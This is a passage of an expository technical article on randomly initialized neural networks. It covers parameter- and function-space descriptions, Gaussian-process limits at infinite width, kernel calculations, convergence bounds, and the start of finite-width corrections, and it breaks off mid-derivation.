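# Parameter-space and function-space descriptions of randomly initialized neural networks

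## How random parameters define a random function

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These are weights, which multiply the signals passing through the network, and biases, which shift them. The architecture is the formula that uses these parameters. Before training, the parameters normally have random values, so an untrained network is a random function, and there are two ways to describe it. A parameter-space description gives the architecture and the probability distribution of the parameters. A function-space description gives the probabilities of the functions themselves, without referring to the parameters. For instance, it gives the probability that the output at a certain input exceeds 1, or how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated.

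The need to pass from parameters to functions arose in Bayesian statistics, where a modeller has to state a prior distribution (a probability for each candidate model) before looking at the data. Hardly anyone has beliefs about individual weights in a neural network, even though the weights are the obvious place to put the prior. In *Priors for Infinite Networks*, Neal (1994) objected that a prior over weights "lacks any direct meaning" and that the prior over functions it implies is what matters. Neal also found that, for suitable weights, this prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process (defined below) as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. Later in the same decade, Williams worked out the covariances for two kinds of hidden unit in *Computing with infinite networks*.

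*Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (Halverson, Maiti and Stoner, 2020) treats a random network as the counterpart of a field in physics, with the Gaussian process corresponding to a field whose particles do not interact. *Symmetry-via-Duality* (Maiti, Stoner and Halverson, 2021) presents the parameter-space and function-space descriptions as dual, and uses the parameters to find symmetries of function distributions that have no known formula.

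### Networks, draws and the ensemble

Write f_θ(x) for the output of a network with parameters θ at the input x. The output is a single real number here; a network with several outputs needs an extra index and no new ideas. A standard architecture has one hidden layer:

f_θ(x) = b + v₁ σ(u₁·x + a₁) + … + v_N σ(u_N·x + a_N)

Each term after b is one hidden unit, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the width N is the number of units. The list θ contains every u, a, v and b, so it has 1,201 entries when the inputs are ten-dimensional and N = 100.

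Initialization draws all the parameters together from the density P(θ), written θ ~ P(θ). Commonly, each parameter is an independent normal variable with mean zero. A second draw gives a second function, and Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the output of one fresh network cannot be the fundamental quantity because no draw is more special than any other. The fundamental object is instead the ensemble, the collection of all networks that such draws can produce, each weighted by its probability. Angle brackets ⟨ ⟩ denote an average over the ensemble, in which the inputs stay fixed and the parameters vary. This is easy to confuse with an average over data, where the network stays fixed and the inputs vary.

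### The distribution over functions

Take some set of functions, say those that are positive at x = 1 and negative at x = 2. Its probability is the probability, under P(θ), of all the parameter settings whose network belongs to the set. Mathematicians call the resulting distribution the pushforward of P(θ) through the map from θ to f_θ. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the general definition: a map h carries a distribution p to the distribution h#p, where

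(h#p)(A) = p(h⁻¹(A))

and h⁻¹(A) stands for everything that h sends into the set A. The notation does not require h to have an inverse, which matters below.

This pushforward is the function density. The term "density" needs care because a density is probability per unit of volume, and the infinite-dimensional space of all functions has no volume that behaves like ordinary length or area. Maiti and colleagues concede that integrals over functions "are not rigorously defined in general", and they suggest reading the function density as the joint distribution of the network's outputs at finitely many inputs x₁, …, x_k. These outputs are k random numbers, so their joint distribution is an ordinary one, and any application of a network involves only finitely many inputs.

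Williams defines a random function in the same way, by its joint distribution on every finite set of inputs. These distributions must be consistent, meaning that dropping an input from the joint distribution on a larger set gives the distribution on the smaller set. A network meets this condition automatically because a single θ produces all the outputs. The definition does not cover questions about all inputs at once, such as whether f is continuous, and answering those requires looking at the architecture.

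There is a formula for the joint density on the chosen inputs:

p(y₁, …, y_k) = ∫ dθ P(θ) δ(y₁ − f_θ(x₁)) … δ(y_k − f_θ(x_k))

Here δ is the Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with total weight one, which keeps only the parameter settings whose outputs are exactly y₁, …, y_k. The formula is exact, but *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) warns that the integral is hard to evaluate in this form. *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) extends the formula to whole functions by choosing a basis for them, keeping finitely many basis members, using one ordinary delta for each, and then taking the limit as the number of members grows.

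Williams used the delta formula to show that a Bayesian prediction requires only the finite-input distribution. Given n training inputs with observed values t, the prediction at a new input x₀ is usually computed by averaging the network's output there over the posterior distribution of the weights. But the probability of the data depends on the weights only through the n outputs at the training inputs. Inserting a delta function for each of those outputs and for the output at x₀ allows the integral over weights to be done first, which leaves the joint distribution of the n + 1 outputs. Two architectures that agree on that distribution therefore make identical predictions, even if their weights are very different. The argument does not extend to training by gradient descent, which updates the parameters directly and so can depend on how the network is parameterized.

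### The smallest example: random lines

Let f(x) = wx, with a single parameter w drawn from the standard normal distribution. Each draw of w gives a straight line through the origin. At the inputs 1 and 2 the outputs are w and 2w, which always have the same sign. Both are positive with probability ½, and the event "positive at 1, negative at 2" has probability zero.

The joint distribution of these two outputs is well defined, but it has no ordinary density. All the probability lies on the line y₂ = 2y₁, which has no area in the plane of pairs (y₁, y₂), so the probability per unit area is infinite on the line and zero off it. The same happens whenever there are more inputs than parameters. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* explains that p must then be read as a density on a surface, the set of output vectors that the network can reach.

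A second parameter repairs the case of two inputs. Let f(x) = wx + b, with b another independent standard normal variable. From the outputs at 1 and 2 one recovers w = y₂ − y₁ and b = 2y₁ − y₂, and the density is

p(y₁, y₂) = (1/2π) exp[−½(5y₁² − 6y₁y₂ + 2y₂²)]

With a third input at x = 3, the outputs again have no ordinary joint density, since f(1) − 2f(2) + f(3) = 0 for every line. Adding independent noise to each output, as Williams does when modelling observed data, gives the noisy outputs an ordinary joint density for any number of inputs.

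### Correlation functions, computed twice

A correlation function is the ensemble average of a product of outputs. The n-point function takes n inputs:

Gₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) = ⟨f(x₁) … f(xₙ)⟩

G₁ is the mean output. If it is zero everywhere, G₂(x, y) is the covariance of the outputs at x and y, and its name is the kernel. One can write the same average as an integral over parameters or as an integral over functions, which on finitely many inputs means an integral over output values:

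Gₙ = ∫ dθ P(θ) f_θ(x₁) … f_θ(xₙ)

Gₙ = ∫ dy₁ … dyₙ p(y₁, …, yₙ) y₁ … yₙ

*Universality of Neural Network Field Theory* (Ferko, Halverson and Mutchler, 2026) calls these the parameter-space and output-space descriptions of the correlation functions. Both descriptions give the same correlation functions at any width, by the general rule for averages under a change of variables. This also holds when there is no ordinary density, if p dy is read as the probability of a small region.

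For the random lines, the parameter integral gives G₂(x, y) = ⟨w²⟩xy = xy, which equals 2 at the inputs 1 and 2. The integral over outputs gives the same value. The outputs at these inputs are pairs (y, 2y) with y standard normal, so the average of y₁y₂ is 2⟨y²⟩ = 2. If neither integral were tractable, one could draw many networks and average the products of their outputs. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of this estimate at the inputs 1 and 2 is about 0.028.

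The two-point function exists only if the average that defines it is finite. If w has a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that ⟨w²⟩ is infinite, the ensemble of lines is still well defined but has no two-point function, and numerical estimates do not converge as the sample grows. This matters in practice because Neal considered heavy-tailed weight distributions of this general kind as priors.

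Two ensembles can share a kernel and still differ. Keep f(x) = wx but draw w uniformly between −√3 and √3. Its variance is again 1, so the kernel is again xy, although no slope now exceeds 1.74. To detect the difference one looks at connected correlation functions, which are what remains of a correlation function after subtracting the products of lower ones. For an ensemble whose odd correlation functions vanish, the connected four-point function is

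C₄ = G₄(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) − G₂(x₁, x₂)G₂(x₃, x₄) − G₂(x₁, x₃)G₂(x₂, x₄) − G₂(x₁, x₄)G₂(x₂, x₃)

For both ensembles of lines, the amount subtracted is 3x₁x₂x₃x₄. C₄ is therefore zero for a normal slope, which has ⟨w⁴⟩ = 3, and −1.2x₁x₂x₃x₄ for the uniform slope, which has ⟨w⁴⟩ = 1.8.

### Gaussian processes and the action

C₄ vanishes for the normal slope because lines with a normal slope are a Gaussian process, though a degenerate one. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean and kernel determine it completely, and all its connected correlation functions beyond the two-point function are zero. Lines with a uniform slope are not a Gaussian process.

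Physicists prefer to work with the action S, which is minus the logarithm of the function density, up to a constant. For a Gaussian process with mean zero, on inputs x₁, …, x_k, it is quadratic in the outputs:

S = ½ Σᵢⱼ yᵢ (K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ yⱼ

where K is the table of kernel values Kᵢⱼ = G₂(xᵢ, xⱼ) and K⁻¹ is its matrix inverse. For the lines with a bias the kernel is xy + 1. At the inputs 1 and 2 its table has rows (2, 3) and (3, 5), the inverse has rows (5, −3) and (−3, 2), and the action is ½(5y₁² − 6y₁y₂ + 2y₂²), in agreement with the density found above. For the lines without a bias the table has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Its determinant is zero, so it has no inverse and the formula gives no action, even though the Gaussian process exists.

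In the notation for whole functions, sums over inputs become integrals and the average of a product becomes

⟨f(x₁) … f(xₙ)⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ Df e^(−S[f]) f(x₁) … f(xₙ)

with Z chosen to make the total probability one. This is the form of the Feynman path integral, and terms in S beyond the quadratic correspond to interactions between particles. Anyone copying formulas should check the factor of ½. Halverson (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI*, prints the quadratic action without it, which would halve the kernel; the 2026 lectures have it.

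### Many parameter settings for one function

Passing from parameters to functions loses information because different parameter settings can give the same function. For example, f(x) = vux is a network with one hidden unit, no biases and no nonlinearity. The settings (u, v) = (1, 6), (2, 3) and (−2, −3) all give the function 6x, as does every other pair whose product is 6. In a wider network, swapping two hidden units along with their weights also leaves the function unchanged. The pushforward adds up the probability of all settings that give the same function, so one cannot in general recover P(θ) from the function density alone. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives this redundancy as a reason to restate results in function space where possible.

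In some architectures, each function comes from only one setting of the parameters. This is true of the line with a bias, where two outputs determine both parameters, and of any sum of fixed, linearly independent functions with random coefficients. Even then, different architectures can produce the same function density. If w₁ and w₂ are independent standard normal variables, f(x) = (w₁ + w₂)x/√2 has the same distribution as wx with w standard normal. Ferko and colleagues point out that any random function can also be described by a trivial network that has one parameter for each input and outputs that parameter.

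### Which description is easier

At width one, the parameter-space description is usually simpler. In the earlier example f(x) = vux, u and v are independent and standard normal, so the correlation functions follow from multiplying known moments. Since ⟨(vu)²⟩ = 1 × 1 = 1 and ⟨(vu)⁴⟩ = 3 × 3 = 9, the kernel is xy and C₄ = 6x₁x₂x₃x₄. The function-space description is much harder to work with. The density of the output at x = 1 is K₀(|y|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function that becomes infinite at zero. The action, which is minus the logarithm of this density, is far from quadratic. According to Maiti and colleagues, a network with N = 1 has few parameters, but its function density is generally too far from Gaussian to approximate by successive corrections.

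At infinite width, the function-space description becomes the simpler one. There are infinitely many parameters, but by the central limit theorem the output is Gaussian when the units are independent and the variance of the output weights shrinks as 1/N. If the mean is zero, the joint distribution of the outputs at three inputs is specified by three variances and three covariances. Bayesian prediction from n training examples reduces to inverting an n × n matrix. Williams noted the paradox that "it may be easier to compute with infinite networks than finite ones".

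The number of parameters is a fair guide to difficulty only for ordinary architectures. In principle, the digits of a single random number between 0 and 1 can encode every parameter of a far larger model, and some map, possibly an extremely complicated one, can recover them. *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width* (2026) concludes that a network with finitely many parameters need not be finite in any practical sense.

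### Why physicists speak of a duality

In physics, a duality is a pair of descriptions of one system that yield the same predictions. Electric–magnetic duality, for example, can turn a theory of strongly interacting electrons into one of weakly interacting magnetic monopoles, where calculation is easier. Maiti and colleagues call each description a "duality frame". They argue that the term "duality" applies to neural networks because one frame is easier to work with at N = 1 and the other at infinite N.

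Halverson wrote in 2025 that the parameter-space and function-space descriptions "should be thought of as a duality". In the 2026 lectures, Halverson is more cautious. He asks which action corresponds to a given architecture and parameter density, and allows that "duality" may be the right word whenever such an action can be found. The two descriptions are dual when both exist. Specifying a network is enough to write down the parameter integral, but the action may be unknown, and one can compute correlation functions without it.

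Every random network defines a distribution over functions, but that distribution may not have a usable density or action. For example, the outputs of a random line through the origin at two inputs have no joint density, because both depend on the same slope. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel alone determines the distribution, so one could start from either the parameter-space or the function-space description.

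"Duality" also has other senses in this literature. The 2026 lectures use "large-N duality" for two architectures that converge to the same Gaussian process. In *Learning from Duality in Neural Network Field Theories*, Capuozzo, Robinson and Suzzoni (2026) study a relation between two different field theories, each with its own neural network construction.

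## Finding the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network

When the mean is zero, finding the Gaussian process that a random network approaches at large width requires calculating the process's kernel and checking that the central limit theorem applies. By this theorem, a sum of many independent random quantities that share one distribution with finite variance is approximately Gaussian after centring and scaling, whatever the distribution's shape. Neal applied the theorem to networks with one hidden layer, and later work extended the argument to deep networks and most other architectures.

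### One hidden layer

Put a factor of 1/√N in front of the sum over hidden units:

f(x) = b + (1/√N) [v₁ σ(u₁·x + a₁) + … + v_N σ(u_N·x + a_N)]

Drawing the output weights with a variance proportional to 1/N has the same effect. Each hidden unit has its own u, a and v, drawn from a common distribution independently of the other units, and v is independent of u and a. The calculation then takes four steps.

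1. Give the output weights mean zero and variance C_w, and give the output bias b a normal distribution with mean zero and variance C_b. If the output weights had a nonzero mean, the mean output would generally grow like √N. The factor 1/√N matters just as much. With 1/N in its place, the sum would shrink to zero, and with no factor its variance would grow without bound.
2. Choose inputs x₁, …, x_k and collect the k outputs in a vector. Apart from the bias, this vector is 1/√N times V₁ + … + V_N, where Vᵢ has the components vᵢσ(uᵢ·x₁ + aᵢ), …, vᵢσ(uᵢ·x_k + aᵢ). The components of one Vᵢ depend on each other, because the same hidden unit produces all of them, but the N vectors are independent.
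3. Check that C_w and the average of σ(u·x + a)² are finite at each chosen input. The multivariate central limit theorem then makes the scaled sum Gaussian as N → ∞, with the covariance of a single Vᵢ. This works for any finite set of inputs, so the limit is a Gaussian process.
4. Calculate the kernel as an integral over the parameters of one hidden unit:

K(x, y) = C_b + C_w ⟨σ(u·x + a) σ(u·y + a)⟩

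The kernel formula holds at any width N. Multiplying out f(x)f(y) gives N² products of hidden units. Products of two different units contain vᵢvⱼ, which averages to zero. The remaining N products have equal averages, so adding them gives a factor of N that cancels the 1/N. Halverson therefore calls the result "exact in N". A network with a single hidden unit has the same kernel as an infinitely wide one, and only the Gaussian form of the distribution requires large N.

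The distribution of the output weights affects the limit only through its variance. Output weights of +1 or −1, chosen by a coin flip, give the same Gaussian process as standard normal ones. The distribution of the hidden weights affects the kernel itself, because step 4 averages over u and a.

### Kernels in closed form

For the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(z, 0), one can do the integral by hand. Take two inputs x and y of length 1 at an angle α, with no biases, C_w = 1, and standard normal hidden weights. Only the part of u that lies in the plane of x and y matters. Let r be its length and φ its angle from x, so that u·x = r cos φ and u·y = r cos(φ − α). The angle is uniform and independent of r, and ⟨r²⟩ = 2. Both cosines are positive only when φ lies between α − π/2 and π/2, so

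K = 2 × (1/2π) ∫ cos φ cos(φ − α) dφ = (1/2π)(sin α + (π − α) cos α)

with the integral over that range. For inputs of other lengths, multiply by |x||y|. Lee, Bahri and colleagues, who generalized the calculation to deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), trace this "arccosine kernel" to work by Cho and Saul in 2009.

The kernel is 0.5 when the angle α between two unit-length inputs is 0 degrees, about 0.159 at 90 degrees and zero at 180 degrees. The outputs at perpendicular inputs therefore have a correlation of 0.159/0.5 = 0.32, which is positive because ReLU units are never negative. In the limit of infinite width, these outputs are jointly Gaussian, and both are positive with probability 0.30. A network with one hidden unit has the same kernel, but the probability is only 1/8 because the unit has to be active at both inputs, which has probability 1/4, and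 its output weight has to be positive.

Williams found a closed form for the error function, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity. Write q(x, y) for the covariance of u·x + a and u·y + a when u and a are normal with mean zero. With C_w = 1 and C_b = 0, the kernel is

K(x, y) = (2/π) arcsin [ 2q(x, y) / √((1 + 2q(x, x))(1 + 2q(y, y))) ]

For unit inputs, standard normal weights and no biases, this gives 0.465 when the angle α between the inputs is 0 and zero when it is 90 degrees. The error function takes negative values as often as positive ones, so perpendicular inputs have uncorrelated outputs.

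### Estimating a kernel by sampling

When the integral has no closed form, one can draw M hidden units and average. Halverson gives the estimate, here with the bias term restored:

K(x, y) ≈ C_b + (C_w/M) Σ σ(u_m·x + a_m) σ(u_m·y + a_m)

The estimate's standard error is C_w times the standard deviation of the product, divided by √M. For ReLU at perpendicular unit inputs, the product has mean 0.159 and mean square ½ × ½ = 0.25, so its standard deviation is √(0.25 − 0.025) = 0.474. With M = 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.0047, or 3% of the kernel's value. Each additional decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many draws.

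Sampling whole networks for this purpose is wasteful. In the same example, the product of two outputs of a wide network has a standard deviation of about 0.525, close to that of a single unit. Averaging over 10,000 networks of width 1,000 gives a standard error of 0.0053 and uses ten million hidden units. The single-unit method gives a slightly smaller standard error with only 10,000 units.

For a network without an output bias, the estimated table of kernel values has rank at most M, the number of sampled units. If there are more inputs than sampled units, the estimated table has no inverse, even if the exact table does. The action then can't be calculated from the estimate, because the calculation requires that inverse.

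### Deep networks

In a deep network, write z^l for the signals that layer l sends on before the next nonlinearity, with z⁰ computed directly from the d-dimensional input and z^L as the output. The weights have mean zero and variance C_w divided by the number of incoming signals, and the biases have variance C_b. Lee and colleagues obtain the kernel of the output by a recursion:

K⁰(x, y) = C_b + C_w (x·y)/d

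K^l(x, y) = C_b + C_w ⟨σ(z) σ(z′)⟩

Here z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances K^(l−1)(x, x) and K^(l−1)(y, y), and covariance K^(l−1)(x, y). For each pair of inputs, K^(l)(x, y) depends on layer l−1 only through these three numbers.

The derivation applies the argument for one hidden layer to each layer in turn. It assumes that the signals z^(l−1) of different units are independent Gaussian processes with kernel K^(l−1). Each unit in layer l adds up many independent terms, so its signal is a Gaussian process with kernel K^l. Two units in this layer receive the same incoming signals but weight them independently, so the covariance between their signals is zero. Because these signals are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent, and the assumption therefore holds for layer l.

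At finite width, the units of a layer are not independent, because they share the random layer beneath them. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the widths to infinity one at a time, starting from the input. They also give a derivation for normal weights that does not depend on the order of the limits. Let the second-moment matrix of a layer contain, for each pair of inputs, the average of σ(z)σ(z′) over the layer's units. Given this matrix, the signals of the next layer are exactly Gaussian at any width. The matrix is random, but its variance shrinks as 1/N, where N is the layer's width, and in the limit the recursion determines its value.

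For ReLU the recursion has a closed form. Let θ be the angle with cos θ = K^(l−1)(x, y)/√(K^(l−1)(x, x)K^(l−1)(y, y)). Then

K^l(x, y) = C_b + (C_w/2π) √(K^(l−1)(x, x) K^(l−1)(y, y)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

In a ReLU network with C_w = 2 and C_b = 0, the variance at each input stays the same from layer to layer. For two perpendicular inputs, the correlation between their signals rises from 0 to 0.318, 0.494, 0.605, 0.681 and 0.736 over five hidden layers, and it tends to 1 as depth increases. An extremely deep ReLU network of infinite width therefore has almost the same output, up to scale, at all inputs. For tanh, the limit depends on C_w and C_b. If the biases dominate, the signals from all inputs become perfectly correlated. If the weights dominate, the signals from even similar inputs drift apart to a fixed correlation below 1. The correlation changes much more slowly with depth on the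 boundary between these regimes.

When the Gaussian average for a nonlinearity has no closed form, Lee and colleagues rescale all inputs to the same length and tabulate the average once, on a grid of variances and correlations. They then interpolate in the table for every pair of inputs at every layer, instead of computing a numerical integral each time. But in very deep networks, the differences between kernel values can become too small for the computer's numerical precision.

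Unlike the kernel for one hidden layer, the deep kernel is not exact at finite width, because the recursion treats z and z′ as Gaussian. A correct simulation of a narrow deep network can therefore disagree with a correct calculation of the recursion. The recursion is still exact for the variance of a ReLU network at a single input, because this needs only ⟨max(z, 0)²⟩ = ½⟨z²⟩, which holds for every distribution symmetric about zero.

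### Which architectures have the limit

In practice, the layers of a network widen together. Matthews, Hron and colleagues (2018) proved the limit for that case in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, allowing the layers to widen at different rates. Hanin later removed the assumption that the weights are normal. Celli (2026) restates the theorem in *Wide neural networks with general weights*: if the weights are independent and have finite moments of all orders, the network converges as a random continuous function on any closed and bounded set of inputs, which is stronger than convergence at finitely many inputs.

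The shape of the distribution still matters in the limit for the biases and the first layer's weights, because the network never averages over a growing number of them. The number of first-layer weights per unit is fixed by the input dimension. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) therefore assumes that both the biases and these weights are normally distributed. If the output bias were uniformly distributed, for example, the limit would be a Gaussian process plus an independent uniform constant.

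Yang proved the most general theorem by treating an architecture as a program. In the basic version, the program can multiply a vector by a random normal matrix or apply a nonlinearity to each coordinate. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, restate the result for continuous nonlinearities that grow at most polynomially. As n grows, averages over the n coordinates of the program's vectors converge with probability one to averages over Gaussian variables and their nonlinear transformations. If g = Wh and g′ = W′h′, the covariance of their coordinates is C_w times the average product of the coordinates of h and h′ when W and W′ are the same matrix, and zero when they are different matrices.

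This rule covers recurrent networks, which apply the same matrix at every time step. Reusing a weight matrix creates correlations between time steps, but the signals remain jointly Gaussian. According to Halverson and colleagues, Yang's results also cover skip connections, convolutions, graph convolutions, pooling, batch and layer normalization, and attention. The result for attention depends on an unusual scaling, which the next part explains.

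The quantity that must go to infinity depends on the architecture. In a fully connected network, it is the number of units in each hidden layer. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces one channel, a map of its responses at every position. The number of channels goes to infinity, as in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018), while the filter and image sizes stay fixed. In an attention network, the number of heads (attention operations that run in parallel) goes to infinity.

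### Where the limit fails

When a network fails to converge to a Gaussian process, usually some random quantity that should average out stays random at infinite width. The network is then Gaussian only for a fixed value of that quantity, and its overall distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Such a mixture has heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same variance. One can measure this with the kurtosis ⟨y⁴⟩/⟨y²⟩² of a zero-mean output y, which is 3 for a Gaussian and larger for the mixture.

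**Heavy-tailed weights.** If the output weights follow a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, the outputs grow without bound under the factor 1/√N, and the correct factor is 1/N. Given the hidden units, the output is then also Cauchy, and its scale is the average of |σ(uᵢ·x + aᵢ)| over the units. As N → ∞, this average tends to a constant, which is about 0.40 for ReLU at a unit input with standard normal hidden weights. The output then exceeds 10 in absolute value in 2.5% of networks, which would almost never happen for a Gaussian output with the ReLU variance of 0.5. At several inputs, the limit is a stable process, the analogue of a Gaussian process for sums with infinite variance, and it has no kernel. If only the hidden weights are heavy-tailed, a network with one hidden layer still has a Gaussian limit when σ is bounded, because the average in step 3 is then finite.

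Suppose one layer in the middle of a deep network has M units while all the others become infinitely wide. The wide layers before it produce M independent Gaussian signals, z₁ to z_M, and the wide layers after it form a Gaussian process that takes these signals as inputs. The resulting composition of Gaussian processes is called a deep Gaussian process and is generally not Gaussian. For example, suppose the M signals have variance 1 and pass without a nonlinearity into a single wide ReLU layer without biases, with standard normal weights divided by √M. Given the signals, the output is Gaussian with a variance proportional to (z₁² + … + z_M²)/M. Without conditioning on the signals, the output has kurtosis 3(1 + 2/M), which is 9 for M = 1, 3.6 for M = 10 and 3.06 for M = 100.

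**Dependent parameters.** A random factor s that multiplies all the output weights of a network does not average out as N grows. If s² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the kernel is the same as for s = 1, but the kurtosis in the limit is 3.75. Sakai and colleagues cite a proof that some networks with weakly correlated weights have the usual limit. If the output weights are normal with variance 1 and every pair has correlation c/N, the limit is still Gaussian, but the kernel gains the term c⟨σ(u·x + a)⟩⟨σ(u·y + a)⟩, because the N² small covariances add up. For ReLU at unit inputs, without biases and with standard normal hidden weights, this term is 0.159c. If the correlation does not shrink with N, the term grows in proportion to N and the variance diverges.

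Each layer of finite width multiplies the variance of the signals by a random factor close to its expected value, and the deviations accumulate with depth. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers of width N, normal weights, C_w = 2 and no biases, each layer's factor has mean 1 and variance 5/N. The kurtosis of the output at one input is therefore 3(1 + 5/N)^L. At width 100, it is 3.8 with five hidden layers and nearly 400 with a hundred. If L and N grow together at a fixed ratio, the kurtosis tends to 3 exp(5L/N). The output is then a Gaussian variable with a random variance, and the logarithm of that variance is approximately normal.

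The general theorem allows much less depth than this calculation. Celli proves that the Gaussian limit holds if the depth grows no faster than a constant multiple of the cube root of log₂ N, and this cube root is only 2.7 for a million units. The theorem covers every nonlinearity with bounded slope and a wide range of weight distributions. For ReLU at one input, with normal weights and suitable variances, the same paper bounds the distance to the Gaussian by a multiple of L/N, which agrees with the kurtosis. If the width stays fixed and only the depth grows, a different central limit theorem applies. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) proves one for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative signals by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The logarithm of the signal's size changes at a constant average rate per layer, called the Lyapunov exponent, with Gaussian fluctuations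 around this trend.

**Attention with the usual scaling.** An attention head takes a sequence of s tokens, such as words, and computes three vectors for each: a query, a key and a value. The score of two tokens is the inner product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by √n, where n is the dimension of these vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The number of scores depends only on the length of the sequence, so increasing n does not average out their randomness. Every coordinate of the output uses the same random weights. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) found in *Infinite attention* that the output of a single head is clearly non-Gaussian even at dimension 1,000.

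Sakai and colleagues derived the exact limit for a finite number of heads. In this limit, the scores are Gaussian and independent of the values, and the output is Gaussian given the scores. With one head, four tokens and uncorrelated values of variance 1, the variance of the output given the scores is the sum of the four squared attention weights. It varies from network to network between ¼, when the weights are equal, and 1, when one token receives all the weight. In simulations with two heads, the distribution of the output approached this limit as n rose from 16 to 1,024.

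Two changes to the network can each recover a Gaussian process. The first, used by Yang, is to divide the scores by n instead of √n. With independent queries and keys, all scores then tend to zero, so every token receives the weight 1/s and the layer only averages its inputs. Hron and colleagues avoid this by initializing the query and key matrices to be equal. The second change is to let the number of heads go to infinity. Hron and colleagues proved that the output then becomes a Gaussian process even with the usual scaling, because the random variance is an average over many independent heads. According to Sakai and colleagues, actual models have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than their embedding dimension, so the mixture describes them more accurately.

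### How fast a network approaches the limit

A limit theorem is of little use for a network of width 500 without a bound on the remaining error. A common measure of this error is the Wasserstein distance W₂, which is the smallest root-mean-square difference over all ways of pairing draws of the network's outputs with draws from the Gaussian process.

Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar give a bound with an explicit constant in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026), adapting a theorem by Basteri and Trevisan. For one hidden layer with normal weights,

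W₂ ≤ C/√N, with C = √⟨‖C_w hhᵀ − K‖²⟩ / √λ

The vector h contains the values of one hidden unit at the chosen inputs. K is the matrix of kernel values without the output bias, λ is its smallest nonzero eigenvalue, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For ReLU at a single input of norm 1, with C_w = 1 and standard normal hidden weights, C = √1.25/√0.5 = 1.58. At width 1,000 the distance is at most 0.05, while the output's standard deviation is 0.71.

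The constant can be misleading when there are several inputs. It is 2.9 for two perpendicular unit inputs but about 256 for two unit inputs one degree apart, because λ is then tiny. At width 1,000, the larger constant gives a bound of 8, which is useless. The actual distance is small, since approximating two almost identical outputs is barely harder than approximating one, so a large bound of this kind is not evidence that a network is far from Gaussian.

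The rate 1/√N can also be improved in this setting. If the matrix of kernel values is invertible, a theorem Trevisan proved in 2023 gives a rate of 1/N, which *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) calls optimal. The fluctuations of the second-moment matrix are of order 1/√N, but their first-order effects cancel in the average over networks, leaving an error of order 1/N. The error can be larger if the weights are not normal. For example, if the output weights are skewed, their third moment contributes an error of order 1/√N.

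*Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) obtains the first rate below for Yang's programs, including those that reuse a weight matrix. In the table, "Lipschitz" means that σ has bounded slope, and the rates assume that all hidden layers have width N.

| Network | Compared at | Distance | Error at most of order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
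| Yang's programs, Lipschitz σ, normal weights | finitely many inputs | Wasserstein | 1/√N | Agazzi and colleagues |
| Any fixed depth, Lipschitz σ, normal weights, invertible kernel table | finitely many inputs | Wasserstein | 1/N | Trevisan |
| Any fixed depth, Lipschitz σ, general weights, normal biases | one input | total variation and Wasserstein | 1/√N | Celli |
| Any fixed depth, σ with three bounded derivatives, general weights, normal biases | one input | total variation and Wasserstein | 1/√N | Giovagnini and colleagues |
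| One hidden layer, polynomial σ, normal weights | all inputs in a closed, bounded region | W₂ for the largest error over the region | 1/√N | Wiederhold and colleagues |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Of the two results for general weights, Celli's allows ReLU but needs sufficiently many finite moments, while the one by Giovagnini and colleagues needs only the third moment but excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Balasubramanian and Ross (2025), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, let the layers widen at arbitrary relative rates, but their bound for one hidden layer shrinks only as N^(−1/6).

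A bound at finitely many inputs does not cover the inputs between them, and it can get worse as their number grows. For polynomial nonlinearities, Wiederhold and colleagues show that the bound on the total error at n inputs grows no faster than √(n/N), so the bound on the error per input does not depend on n. They can therefore fill a region with an ever finer grid and bound the largest error over the whole region.

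The argument does not extend to ReLU, because it relies on the rank of the kernel table staying bounded as inputs are added. Among the earlier results surveyed, the bound for whole functions that covers ReLU is far weaker. It applies to inputs on a sphere, and in ten dimensions it shrinks roughly as N^(−1/78). Nobody has shown that ReLU networks converge this slowly. The known lower bound on the error, derived from a single input, is of order 1/N.

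## Calculating the corrections at finite width

With one hidden layer, a network of any width has the same kernel as its infinitely wide limit, so the first finite-width correction appears in the connected four-point function C₄. Calculating C₄ requires another average over the parameters, and most of the work is keeping track of which hidden units coincide. For deep networks, the calculation also requires a recursion over the layers. If the parameters are dependent, C₄ can stay nonzero even at infinite width.

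### The four-point function of one hidden layer

Write h(x) = σ(u·x + a) for the value of a hidden unit, so that f(x) = (1/√N) Σ vᵢhᵢ(x). The output weights have mean zero, variance C_w and fourth moment μ₄ = ⟨v⁴⟩. A normal output bias would change only the kernel, so the calculation can leave it out. The four-point function is a sum over four hidden units:

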